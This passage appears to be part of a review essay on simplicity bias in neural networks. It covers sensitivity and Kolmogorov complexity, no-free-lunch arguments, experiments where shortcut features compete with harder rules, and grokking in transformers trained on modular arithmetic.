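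Sensitivity and noise stability can also disagree. The parity of three of the 21 bits has a total sensitivity of 3, lower than majority's 3.7. But if each bit flips with probability 25%, the parity's output stays the same 56% of the time and majority's 67%. About 2.7 of majority's 3.7 comes from terms in its Fourier expansion that multiply five or more inputs. Heavy noise nearly eliminates the contribution of these terms, but this has little effect on how often the output stays the same, because they account for only about 23% of the sum of squared coefficients.

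### Short to state, hard to find

With bits written as 1 and −1, parity is a longer version of $x_1x_2x_3$, which SGD learns slowly because knowing only some of the inputs gives no information about the answer. In the version Paren studies, the label is the parity of a hidden half of the bits. Writing down which bits matter takes at most 21 bits, but there are 352,716 ways to choose 11 bits out of 21. Description length measures the bits needed to write down the answer and doesn't include the work of finding it. Paren cites proofs that any learner relying on averages over the data, as gradient descent essentially does, needs exponentially many queries to learn the hardest parities. Haris and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin, who found that transformers struggle to learn parity even though they can represent it.

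The bias against parity exists before training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their later paper, describe a function of five bits whose outputs are 1001 repeated eight times. It has low Lempel-Ziv complexity and is just the negated parity of the last two bits, giving 1 when they are equal. But the network never produced it in a hundred million random draws of the weights.

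Mingard and colleagues also report that trained networks can do worse than chance on unseen inputs of a parity function. A likely reason is that networks tend to give similar inputs the same answer, while flipping any single bit of a parity function's input changes the correct answer.

### How far the measures agree in practice

On small Boolean functions, the measures mostly agree. Mingard and colleagues report that Lempel-Ziv complexity correlates well with the number of operations in a logical expression for the function. It also correlates with the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a nearby input with a different answer. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that sensitivity correlates with other measures in transformers. The contrast between networks with small and large random weights remained when Mingard and colleagues replaced Lempel-Ziv complexity with logical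 expression size, or with a cruder measure based only on the balance of zeros and ones among the outputs.

The crude measure helps show what the bias consists of. Theory shows that a single unit with random weights and no constant term is equally likely to produce each balance of zeros and ones it can produce, whereas coin flips would almost always come out near half and half. Some of the bias towards simple functions is therefore a bias towards lopsided ones, but not all of it, because the alternating pattern 0101… came up much more often than the average balanced function. Mingard and colleagues say in the preprint that, as far as they know, nobody has made these comparisons on images such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the evidence that the measures agree comes from functions with a few input bits.

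Haris and colleagues tested sensitivity on language models and found it a poor guide. They measured how strongly each of 256 tokens influenced the output of GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, using a version of influence for continuous inputs. By a theorem, a function with low sensitivity depends almost entirely on a few inputs, but here the theorem allowed up to 1,024 tokens to have at least a tenth of the total influence each, more than the text contained. The researchers found between five and ten such tokens, though there can never be more than ten. Noise stability gave tighter limits on how much of the models' behaviour can depend on products of 15 or more tokens, about a tenth of the limit from sensitivity for RoBERTa and a sixth for GPT-2.

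These models are simple in the sense that a few tokens have most of the influence on their output. But the most influential tokens were consistently the first and the last, whatever the text was about, so a model influenced by only a few tokens does not necessarily rely on the words a reader would consider important.

### Every predictor is simple in some language

The disagreements would matter less if one measure were the correct one. Kolmogorov complexity is the usual candidate, since it allows every program. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that it cannot settle which measure is correct. He examines a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method considers all the programs whose output begins with the data so far, gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, and predicts the next symbol from the weighted total. The method cannot be computed,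 but in theory it eventually learns any pattern a program can generate.

Sterkenburg first points out that probabilities and code lengths are interchangeable, so any predictor defines a code that gives short descriptions to the sequences it favours. Suppose someone fills a table for a function of 21 bits with two million coin flips, and a learner gives that table a prior probability of one half. A code can reserve "0" for the table and put "1" in front of every ordinary description. The random table then has a one-bit description, and the learner is biased towards simplicity by this measure. Claiming that a network has a simplicity bias is therefore uninformative unless the description language is chosen independently of the network. Defining simple features as those that networks learn easily has the same problem, because networks then learn simple features first by definition.

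The standard answer is the invariance theorem. If $K_U$ and $K_V$ are the complexities in two general-purpose programming languages, then

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

for every $x$, where $c$ depends on the languages but not on $x$. The reason is that a program in one language can run in the other with an interpreter in front of it. If the longer of the two interpreters takes 5,000 bits, the complexities never differ by more than about 5,000 bits. As the data grow, the difference per symbol shrinks to nothing.

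Sterkenburg replies that the order of the choices matters. If the languages are fixed first and the data then grows, the languages agree in the end. But if a finite object is fixed first, two languages can be chosen that disagree about it by any amount. The 7-bit functions have tables of 128 bits, so with a constant of 5,000 bits the theorem puts no useful limit on how much two languages can disagree about them. The theorem is also weak where the simplicity premise most depends on it, in comparing rules that predict the text equally well. A constant of 5,000 bits is negligible next to trillions of words of text, but if a shortcut takes 2,000 bits to describe and an equally predictive general rule takes 3,000, a change of language could reverse which one is simpler.

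Real compressors lack even the long-run guarantee, because they are computable and Kolmogorov complexity is not. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method if one picks a suitable language and limits on computation. This weakens Sutskever's description of training as a miniature version of the ideal compressor, since the same description fits every learning program.

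Solomonoff's method succeeds because it includes every computable pattern, not because it prefers short programs. Suppose a predictor averages many others and gives predictor $i$ a starting weight of $w_i$. The average assigns any sequence at least $w_i$ times the probability that $i$ assigns it, so its total loss exceeds that of $i$ by at most $-\log_2 w_i$ bits. For a weight of 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence. This bound holds for any choice of weights, including weights that don't favor short programs.

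The Boolean experiments are still informative despite this objection. Valle Pérez and colleagues chose Lempel-Ziv complexity for reasons unrelated to networks, and the result could have gone the other way, as it partly did for networks with large random weights. Sterkenburg accepts that such a match between networks, a popular compression method and real data is interesting and possibly significant. On this reading, the experiments found a bias towards functions that are simple as measured by one family of compressors, and which problems that bias suits is a separate question.

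### No free lunch

A preference for simplicity cannot suit every problem. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learners do equally well on unseen cases, averaged over every possible labelling. Suppose a learner has seen some examples of a yes/no function and predicts the answer for a new input. For every function that agrees with the examples and answers yes for that input, another agrees with the examples and answers no, so any learner is right half the time on average. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

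Losses on other functions must therefore offset what a simplicity bias gains on simple ones, but those losses can be tiny. Only about one function in a billion has a complexity at least 30 bits below the maximum. A learner could predict all of those perfectly and still average less than a millionth of a percentage point below chance on the rest. The losses can also be concentrated on particular functions, as with parity.

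No predictor that a computer can run will learn every pattern that a computer can generate, according to an argument that Sterkenburg traces to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it.

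### The reply that real data are structured

Several researchers reply that these averages are irrelevant because nobody meets a typical labelling. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, put this into a theorem of their own. For $n$ random labels in $C$ classes, with high probability, no classifier $p$ has an average loss in bits much below

$$\log_2 C - \frac{K(p)}{n}$$

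so a classifier can save only about as many bits on the labels as it takes to describe the classifier itself. Real labels behave differently. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on image collections and tables, compressed the weights, and found that the weights and the remaining errors together usually took far fewer bits than the labels alone.

In their most telling experiment, they turned each row of data tables on subjects such as airline delays into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the pictures. Convolutional networks suit photographs because neighbouring pixels are related, which is not true of the columns in a table. The networks still did well, and an upper bound on their error, calculated from the compressed size of their weights, was close to the actual error. Goldblum and colleagues therefore attribute nearly all of the success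 to a general bias toward low complexity.

They also tested language models on number sequences from short formulas, such as $(2+i)\times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. Untrained GPT-2 networks showed a similar bias on strings of ten binary symbols, but there complexity was measured by the length of the shortest block that generates the string by repetition.

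Ard Louis, the senior author of the Boolean studies, gives a similar answer with Mingard and colleagues. They attribute generalisation to the combination of structured data and a simplicity bias just strong enough to offset the growing number of functions at higher complexity. In the preprint, they call complete ignorance about the data "an extremely odd state of affairs". Expecting the target to fall even a few bits short of the maximum complexity helps, since each bit halves the number of candidates. They cite estimates that MNIST images, with 784 pixels each, vary along only about 15 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 numbers each, along about 35.

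### Which kind of structure

The reply succeeds against the no-free-lunch theorems, because their average over all labellings is the wrong one to use if labels are compressible at all. But compressibility is a very weak condition. The data can be compressible, and the network biased towards compressible functions, without the two matching. Parity labels, for example, have a very short description, and networks are biased towards short descriptions by several measures, yet networks do badly on parity. For a good match, the data need to be simple in the particular way that the network favours.

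The experiment with the tables is evidence of such a match, because nobody designed convolutional networks for tables. But the data sets came from a public collection for machine learning, where people are more likely to contribute problems that some method can solve. In their work on activation functions, Teney and colleagues got better results on tables with functions that weakened the simplicity bias, so the usual bias is good enough for such data but not ideal. The result for GPT-3 may also reflect its training data, since written text contains many more simple number sequences than complicated ones.

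The guarantee also measures complexity as the compressed size of the network's weights. That is legitimate for predicting error, because the bound holds for any language fixed in advance, but a function that takes few bits to write as weights need not be one that a person could state briefly. For example, a vote among the 21 bits could give each bit its own arbitrary weight, to eight bits of precision. A single unit computes this vote with one flat boundary, and its total sensitivity is at most 3.7, because no weighted vote has higher total sensitivity than the plain majority. The vote is therefore simpler than parity by both measures, and a network would learn it far more easily, even though stating it means listing 168 bits of weights and parity can be stated in one sentence.

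*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that the usual preference for simple functions should be reversed on hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to produce object recognition, and engineers failed at it for decades, so a very simple function that seems to recognise objects probably relies on a superficial feature of the training examples. This is compatible with the reply from structured data. A bias towards simplicity rules out the enormous number of random tables, but the shortest remaining function that fits a narrow set of examples can still be a shortcut. Mingard and colleagues mention shortcuts but treat them as separate from the question of why networks generalise at all. Their evidence therefore supports the first half of the simplicity premise, that training selects simple functions in some sense, but leaves the second half open.

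Transformers also cannot compute some functions that short rules describe. Evaluating an expression with nested brackets, for example, takes a short rule that applies to its own results as many times as necessary. Goldblum and colleagues concede that a transformer cannot carry out many such algorithms because it does a limited amount of computation for each input. They cite work by Liu and colleagues (2022) in which transformers solved these problems with shortcuts that generalised poorly. Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more computation for each answer, but the length of text it can take into account still limits that computation. In these cases a person would name a short rule that fits all the data, but the network learns something else because that is simpler for it to compute.

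## Experiments in which an easy feature competes with a harder rule

In most data, it is hard to tell which feature a network has learned to use because the predictive features usually agree. To find out, researchers build training data in which an easy feature and a harder one both predict the label, then test the network on data where the two disagree. An easy feature that predicts well in training but fails when conditions change is called a shortcut. The standard examples come from image classifiers. Networks trained on ImageNet classify mostly by texture, whereas people classify by shape. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that such a network might misclassify a hairless cat because its wrinkled skin resembles an elephant's.

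### Networks that use only the easiest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data whose features differ in how many cuts it takes to separate two classes. Each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to identify the class. The easy feature lay between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single cut at zero separated them. Each of the other 49 features had a range divided into five intervals that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four cuts. Shah and colleagues then rotated the data, so that each number the network received was a mixture of all the features.

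To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. This breaks the feature's link with the label and leaves everything else unchanged. Shuffling the easy feature reduced the networks to guessing. Shuffling all 49 harder features at once changed none of the answers, and the scores behind the answers stayed essentially the same. The same happened with 249 harder features. But when they removed the easy feature, the same networks learned the harder ones from the same number of examples and classified everything correctly.

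They repeated the test with pictures that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other always paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs.

In these data the easy feature is enough for a perfect score, so a network that uses it has almost no gradient left to change it further. Shah and colleagues argue that a network that combined all the features would be much harder to fool with small changes to the input, but combining them would barely lower the training loss.

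In another version of the data, a tenth of the examples had an easy feature between −0.1 and 0.1, where it carried no information. A network that used only this feature could therefore be right at most 95% of the time. Each of the harder features, which now had seven stretches, still gave the answer every time. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks of six sizes and searched over the training settings for each. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and about 50% when the easy feature was shuffled. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, more than the easy feature allows, so they must have fitted many of the uninformative examples individually. Without the easy feature, networks of the same sizes reached 100% on new examples. Two common remedies, combining the votes of several independently trained networks and training on inputs altered to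 mislead the network, did not stop networks from ignoring the harder features.

This is strong evidence that a simple feature can displace a better one, in data built to make the features separable. A natural photograph doesn't come with a list of features to shuffle. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that demonstrations of this kind use partly artificial data because nobody has a general and rigorous definition of a feature.

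### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a shortcut feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Networks use highly available features more than their predictivity justifies.

Hermann and colleagues varied the size of a shortcut feature in the input independently of how well it predicted the label. Each example started as two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature, and the sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time. The network received 100 numbers, made by multiplying each hidden number by a random direction and a scale factor and adding the results. Raising the shortcut's scale made it larger in the input without making it more informative. The two hidden numbers were correlated, and even an ideal classifier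 would use the shortcut to some extent, so the researchers calculated how much it would and counted only reliance beyond that as shortcut bias.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. If the shortcut's scale was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. This bias toward the larger-scale feature was stronger in deeper networks. It was clear in networks with ReLU or tanh units and weak in networks without nonlinear units. The weak bias without nonlinear units fits the linear network that learned about animals and plants, where the size of a pattern affected only when the network learned it.

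Hermann and colleagues derived the direction of the bias for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let $a$ be a feature's scale and $\mu$ the distance of its average from zero in each class, which is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. A linear network has no bias at any scale. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$, so the 85% feature wins once its scale is more than about 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. The derivation relies on several approximations and does not give the size of the bias, which could be tiny near that threshold because the difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the quantity they study. The experiments on depth used a shortcut with 64 times the scale.

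In images, scale corresponds to the area a feature covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as a clue to the label. The network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable clue. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pictured against land or water. The type of bird matched the label in 99% of training images, and they varied how often the background did. As the background matched more often, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier.

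Hermann and colleagues inferred from networks' excessive reliance on backgrounds that the background is the more available feature. On its own, this inference is circular, because "available" would mean only that networks over-use the feature. They avoided the circularity by changing the images. Making the bird larger, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on the birds, as one would expect if area and colour make the background easy to extract.

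Measuring availability directly is harder. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a feature's measured availability rises with its correlation with the right answer, so the measurement does not fully separate the two properties. In Waterbirds, land birds are so common that "it is a land bird" is a good guess, and a network can learn more than one shortcut of this kind. The measurement missed a shortcut that the network learned later than another one.

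### Learning as the choice of the cheapest description

Hermann's two properties correspond to the two terms of a two-part code. A feature that is hard to extract makes the model longer, and an unreliable one makes the labels cost more. Marty and colleagues use this correspondence to predict when a network will give up one feature for another. They treat learning as the choice of the model $p$ that minimises

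$$L(p) + N\cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x\,\|\,p_x)\big]$$

where $L(p)$ is the description length of the model and $N$ is the number of training examples. For an input $x$, $p^*_x$ gives the true probabilities of the labels and $p_x$ the model's probabilities. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the number of bits per label by which the model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor.

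Marty and colleagues consider three kinds of model for data from several environments. An environment is a source of data, such as a place where photographs are taken, within which the link between a feature and the label is fixed. In the bird example, a shortcut model uses the water in the background, while a general rule uses the bird's feathers and beak. An environment-specific model identifies a picture's source from small clues, then uses whatever predicts the label in pictures from that source. It is therefore the most accurate of the three on the training data, but it can fail on pictures from a new source.

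Suppose the shortcut takes $100 + 0.11N$ bits in total, the general rule takes $1{,}100 + 0.01N$ bits, and the environment-specific model, which predicts as well as possible, takes 11,100 bits regardless of $N$.

| Training examples | Shortcut | General rule | Environment-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 210 | 1,110 | 11,100 |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 11,100 |
| 100,000 | 11,100 | 2,100 | 11,100 |
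| 1,000,000 | 110,100 | 11,100 | 11,100 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,100,100 | 101,100 | 11,100 |

The general rule needs 1,000 more bits than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits on each label, so its total code length becomes shorter at $N = 10{,}000$. The environment-specific model needs another 10,000 bits and saves another 0.01 bits on each label, so its total becomes the shortest at $N = 1{,}000{,}000$. An ideal learner would use the general rule only between these two points.

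There may also be no dataset size at which the general rule wins. If the environment-specific model took 1,150 bits to describe, it would overtake the shortcut at about 9,500 examples, before the general rule did, and an ideal learner would never choose the general rule. More data therefore helps against a simple shortcut but not against a complicated one that predicts better than the rule. Where the general rule does win for a range of dataset sizes, a preference for simplicity keeps the learner on it for longer by delaying the switch to the complicated shortcut.

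### Coloured digits with a watermark

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on a version of Colored MNIST, in which a network has to classify a coloured handwritten digit as below five or not. The general rule is to classify by the digit's shape. The pictures come from two environments. In one, low digits are green and high digits red, and in the other the colours are reversed. If three quarters of the pictures come from the first environment, colour alone gives the right answer 75% of the time.

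The third feature is a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge. Each environment has its own set of random patterns, so a network that has memorised them can identify the environment and then predict the label exactly from the colour. Adding patterns makes this more complicated to learn.

Marty and colleagues set up two experiments. In the first, colour competed with shape. There was no watermark, three quarters of the pictures came from one environment, and the shape always gave the right label. Colour was a simple shortcut that left about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. In the second, shape competed with a watermark. The environments were equally common, so colour alone did not help predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels before colouring the digits, so shape gave the right label only 85% of the time and left about 0.61 bits of uncertainty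 per label. Colour and watermark together predicted even the flipped labels. There were 50 watermark patterns for each environment.

To predict the switches, Marty and colleagues had to estimate $L(p)$. They made a separate data set for each feature by shuffling all the other features, and trained networks on increasing amounts of it. They calculated a feature's description length as the length of Blier and Ollivier's prequential code minus the final network's code length for the same data, so by this measure a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. They also included partly trained networks among the candidates, because a network might do best by learning a feature only approximately.

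They then trained new networks on data with all the features present, using training sets of many sizes. They measured reliance on a feature by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled it. Networks trained on smaller sets relied on colour and those trained on larger sets relied on shape, with the switch close to the predicted point. In the other contest, reliance on the shape peaked at intermediate sizes and then gave way to the watermark. Making colour less reliable caused the switch to shape to happen at a smaller training size, and making the shape less reliable did the same for the switch to the watermark. Adding watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermark. Across all the configurations, the predicted and observed switch sizes had a correlation of 0.976 and were also close in value.

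The networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal learner switches all at once. Marty and colleagues attribute the difference to their candidate models, each of which uses only one kind of feature. A real network near the switching point can use some of the harder feature while still partly using the easier one.

$L(p)$ depends on the learner, as a sceptic following Sterkenburg could object, because it comes from training the same kind of network whose behaviour it is supposed to predict. The experiment is still a test, because the description lengths come from data with one feature at a time, and adding up two numbers might not have predicted the outcome when the features competed. The result therefore supports a claim about how networks trade off ease of learning against accuracy, but it does not show that the features that are easy for networks to learn are the ones a person would call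 simple.

The theory also helps explain the noisy version of Shah's data, where networks kept the easy feature although they had enough data to learn a harder one. Under the prequential measure, each label adds up to one bit to the code length until the network has learned the feature. If learning the harder feature takes 5,000 examples, it adds about 5,000 bits. The easy feature leaves a tenth of the labels undetermined, at one bit each, so the harder one saves only 0.1 bits per label and needs about 50,000 examples to make up for those 5,000 bits. By this measure, a network can therefore have ten times as much data as it needs to learn the harder feature alone and still get a shorter code with the easy one.

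The networks in the experiment were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and all started from random weights. Marty and colleagues did not try larger ones because measuring a description length takes many complete training runs. They also suggest that pretraining on a broad collection of data shortens the description of a general rule, because some of the structure is already in the weights, so the network would switch to the rule with less data. They inferred this from the theory and did not test it.

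### Wrong rules learned from noisy inputs

A network can also learn a simpler function instead of the true one because errors in the training inputs make the simpler one fit as well. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on bit strings. They computed each label from a clean string, then flipped each bit with some probability before giving the string to the network. They tested whether a network trained only on noisy strings would give the right answers on clean ones.

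Noise can change which function is the best one to learn. Suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and noise then flips each bit 30% of the time. If the network receives 111, the chance that the original was also 111 is $0.7^3$, or about 34%, so the best guess is 0. The best guess is also 0 for every other input. On noisy data, always answering 0 is wrong 12.5% of the time, while the true rule is wrong 16.4% of the time, though it is never wrong on clean data. A learner that perfectly minimises its training loss on noisy data would therefore learn the constant answer even without a bias towards simplicity.

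For parity, and for the majority of an odd number of bits, the true rule is also the best guess from noisy inputs. Transformers did well on these tasks. Peters and colleagues tested majorities of three or five bits hidden among 20 to 50, with 300 training runs for each network type and noise level. At modest noise, the median transformer did better than the best LSTM, an older network that reads a sequence one element at a time. For the parity of four bits among 20, many runs of both networks failed, but transformers succeeded more often when the inputs were noisy.

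Peters and colleagues then drew 3,200 random functions that depend on only some of ten bits. Transformers usually failed to learn these functions from noisy inputs, although their accuracy on new noisy inputs was close to the best possible and they had memorised little. They had instead learned the function that gives the best guess from noisy bits, which differed from the true function and was simpler by total sensitivity. For random functions of many bits, Peters and colleagues proved that noise with a flip rate of 20% reduces the sensitivity of the best guess to about 34% of the number of bits, compared with 50% for the true function. In their samples, the two functions were usually the same at flip rates below about 10%.

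These failures do not establish that simplicity bias is to blame, since the simpler function also had the lower loss. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a case in which the losses were nearly equal. They chose a function of eight bits that gives 1 if exactly three or four of the bits are 1. At a flip rate of 20%, the best guess from the noisy bits is a simpler function, which gives 1 when two, three or four of them are 1. On noisy data, the simpler function is right 62.4% of the time and the true rule 62.0%, but their sensitivities differ more, at about 2.6 and 3.5 respectively. On clean data, the simpler function is wrong whenever exactly two bits are 1, which happens in 11% of cases.

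The transformers moved towards the simpler function. The LSTMs also failed to learn the true rule, but they failed because they memorised their training data. When Peters and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers could learn the true rule, though only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. This is fairly good evidence that a preference for low sensitivity kept the transformers from the true rule, since reversing the preference changed the result. The added term did not help with the majority of four bits, for which the best guess under heavy noise is much more accurate than the true rule.

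Peters and colleagues suggest that the same thing could harm language models, which learn exact skills such as arithmetic from text that contains mistakes. But they say that noise in natural data may be too weak for this, and that their theory covers independent errors in uniformly random bits. Mistakes in text are rarely independent, and nobody knows whether realistic errors would simplify the best guess in the same way.

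### Transformers and plain networks on competing parities

The experiments so far used different kinds of network on different tasks, so they do not show how the type of network affects the competition. Paren trained small transformers and plain feed-forward networks on the same data. Each feature is one of Paren's hidden parities. Lengthening the string of bits makes the parity harder to learn, and making the parity wrong for a fraction of examples makes it less predictive. A data set can contain several such features.

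When the data contained one noisy feature, the transformers handled noise better than the plain networks, which tended to memorise the wrong labels. The plain networks handled long strings better, especially with more data. On noiseless data, they learned parities over 16 bits from 8,000 examples and over 22 bits from 80,000.

More data could make the transformers worse. With 10,000 training steps, they did best on 8,000 examples. Given 80,000 examples of an 18-bit parity, they did not fit the training data, and their accuracy stayed at about 51%. When every example was new, they failed on strings of 12 bits or more. But when Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformers learned longer parities from larger data sets, up to 20 bits with 240,000 examples. The theory of the shortest description identifies the best solution for a given amount of data, but it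 does not predict whether the optimiser will reach that solution in the time available, and the transformers sometimes did not.

With two competing features, the networks' behavior largely matched the theory. One feature was an 8-bit parity that was right 85% of the time, and Paren varied the length and reliability of the other. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use whichever feature was better.

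The results were less encouraging when a reliable but complex feature competed with several simple ones. Paren combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with a strong feature that was always right. A majority vote of the weak features is right about 68% of the time. Trained on 8,000 examples, plain networks and transformers both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the strong feature on new examples if it had ten or more bits. The exception was when the weak features had only two bits each, where the networks failed only if the strong feature had 14 bits. When trained on an unlimited supply of new examples, the plain networks improved, but the transformers often got worse and sometimes learned nothing.

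Paren also ordered five features, from a 4-bit parity that was right 60% of the time to a 12-bit parity that was always right. Each feature after the first classified some examples that no earlier feature could. A small transformer trained on 8,000 examples reached nearly 78% accuracy, close to what the middle feature alone would give and well above any plain network. With more data the plain networks did better, and the transformers never fitted the whole training set.

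Paren attributes both the resistance to noise and the trouble with complex features to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The comparison with plain networks cannot establish that the architecture is responsible, because the two differed in other ways. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights, a lower learning rate, and two forms of regularisation that the plain network lacked. Paren chose the sizes so that neither kind of network would trivially succeed or fail, and does not present the results as a head-to-head test. The finding that a transformer can fail to learn a complex feature within its training budget does not depend on the comparison.

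### Large models and varied text

Marty's formula suggests that a large language model's training text should be enough to overcome many shortcuts. $N$ is the number of tokens at which a shortcut and a rule would give different predictions, which can be far smaller than the size of the corpus. In the worked example, the general rule became the better choice after 10,000 cases. A question that comes up once in a billion tokens comes up 10,000 times in ten trillion. If a similar threshold applied, the model would do better with the rule for any question more common than that.

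By the same arithmetic, environment-specific solutions are worth learning for questions that come up more than once in ten million tokens. Text is full of clues to its source, such as spelling, formatting and topic, and a language model lowers its loss by using them. Variety in the training text penalizes shortcuts that fail in some sources, which in Marty's theory is one way to make the switch to a general rule happen earlier, but it does not make clues to the source less useful. A large model could therefore have learned to avoid the crude shortcuts in these experiments and still depend on regularities that hold only in the sources it has seen.

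The numbers in that calculation are invented, and nobody has measured them for a language model. Prequential coding needs many training runs from scratch and a data set that isolates one feature, and neither is practical at the scale of a language model. Paren's transformers also did worst when they never saw an example twice. Language models see much of their text only once or a few times, but their tasks overlap far more than random parities do, so it is unclear whether the same slowdown applies to them.

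A language model also has a different training objective from the networks in these studies. In Shah's stacked pictures, the network only had to predict one of two labels, and the digit was enough to do that. A network that also had to predict the pixels would have had to learn something about cars and trucks. A language model has to predict every token, so a harder feature that is useless for one answer can still be necessary for predicting the words around it. The model is therefore more likely to represent the harder feature somewhere, but a tester can find out which feature it uses for a given answer only by trying inputs where the two features point to different answers.

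## Experiments in which a general rule competes with memorisation

Instead of learning a general rule or a shortcut, a network can store its training cases one by one, which fits any training data perfectly. The best evidence for the simplicity premise comes from small networks that first memorised their training cases and then, long after they had stopped making training errors, replaced the memorised cases with a general rule. Researchers call this grokking.

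Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. In addition modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. In the best-known run, the network was trained on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. On the other half it improved very little until about 100,000 steps, and it took nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right.

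The delay before generalisation depended strongly on the amount of training data. For one task, when the network trained on about a quarter of all equations, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With large training sets there was hardly any delay. On some operations, including $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised, even when it trained on 95% of the equations. That formula is short, so a short formula does not guarantee that a network will generalise.

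### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The trained network adds $a$ and $b$ in four steps:

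1. It turns each number into a position on a circle, by storing $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$, the frequency, says how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. It adds the two angles, $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$, with the school identity $\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v$ and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.
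4. It repeats this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

Wrapping around takes no extra step, because a full turn of the circle returns to the same point. The network needs several frequencies because any single one gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer's total is about 1.4 and the right answer's is 5.

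Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than guessing. The circle meets the definition of internal structure because it mirrors how the numbers wrap around and the network uses it to produce its answers. The analysis took a great deal of manual work, even though the network performs only one task.

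They also followed the five frequencies through training. Over the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs without using these frequencies. From then until about 9,400 passes, the loss on both training and test pairs stayed flat, but the network relied more and more on the five frequencies to answer the training pairs. The loss on test pairs dropped suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised table. The network had therefore built the rule well before its test accuracy jumped.

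### The rule needs smaller weights

The memorised table already gave the right answer to every training pair, so something other than accuracy must have favoured the rule. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to weight decay, which has the effect of adding a penalty to the loss:

$$L + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that gets every training case right can still lower $L$ by giving the right answers higher scores, since it then predicts them with more confidence. Higher scores require larger weights, which raise the penalty. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one computation, and one circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Training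 therefore moves weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

A table of memorised answers has to grow with each new example, while a rule does not. The table should therefore be more efficient for very small training sets, and the rule should be more efficient above some critical size. This is the same crossover as in the shortcut experiments, but measured in squared weights instead of bits. Varma and colleagues checked the premise by training some networks on random labels, which the networks could only memorise, and others on so much data that these relied almost entirely on the trigonometric rule. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, but the others did not.

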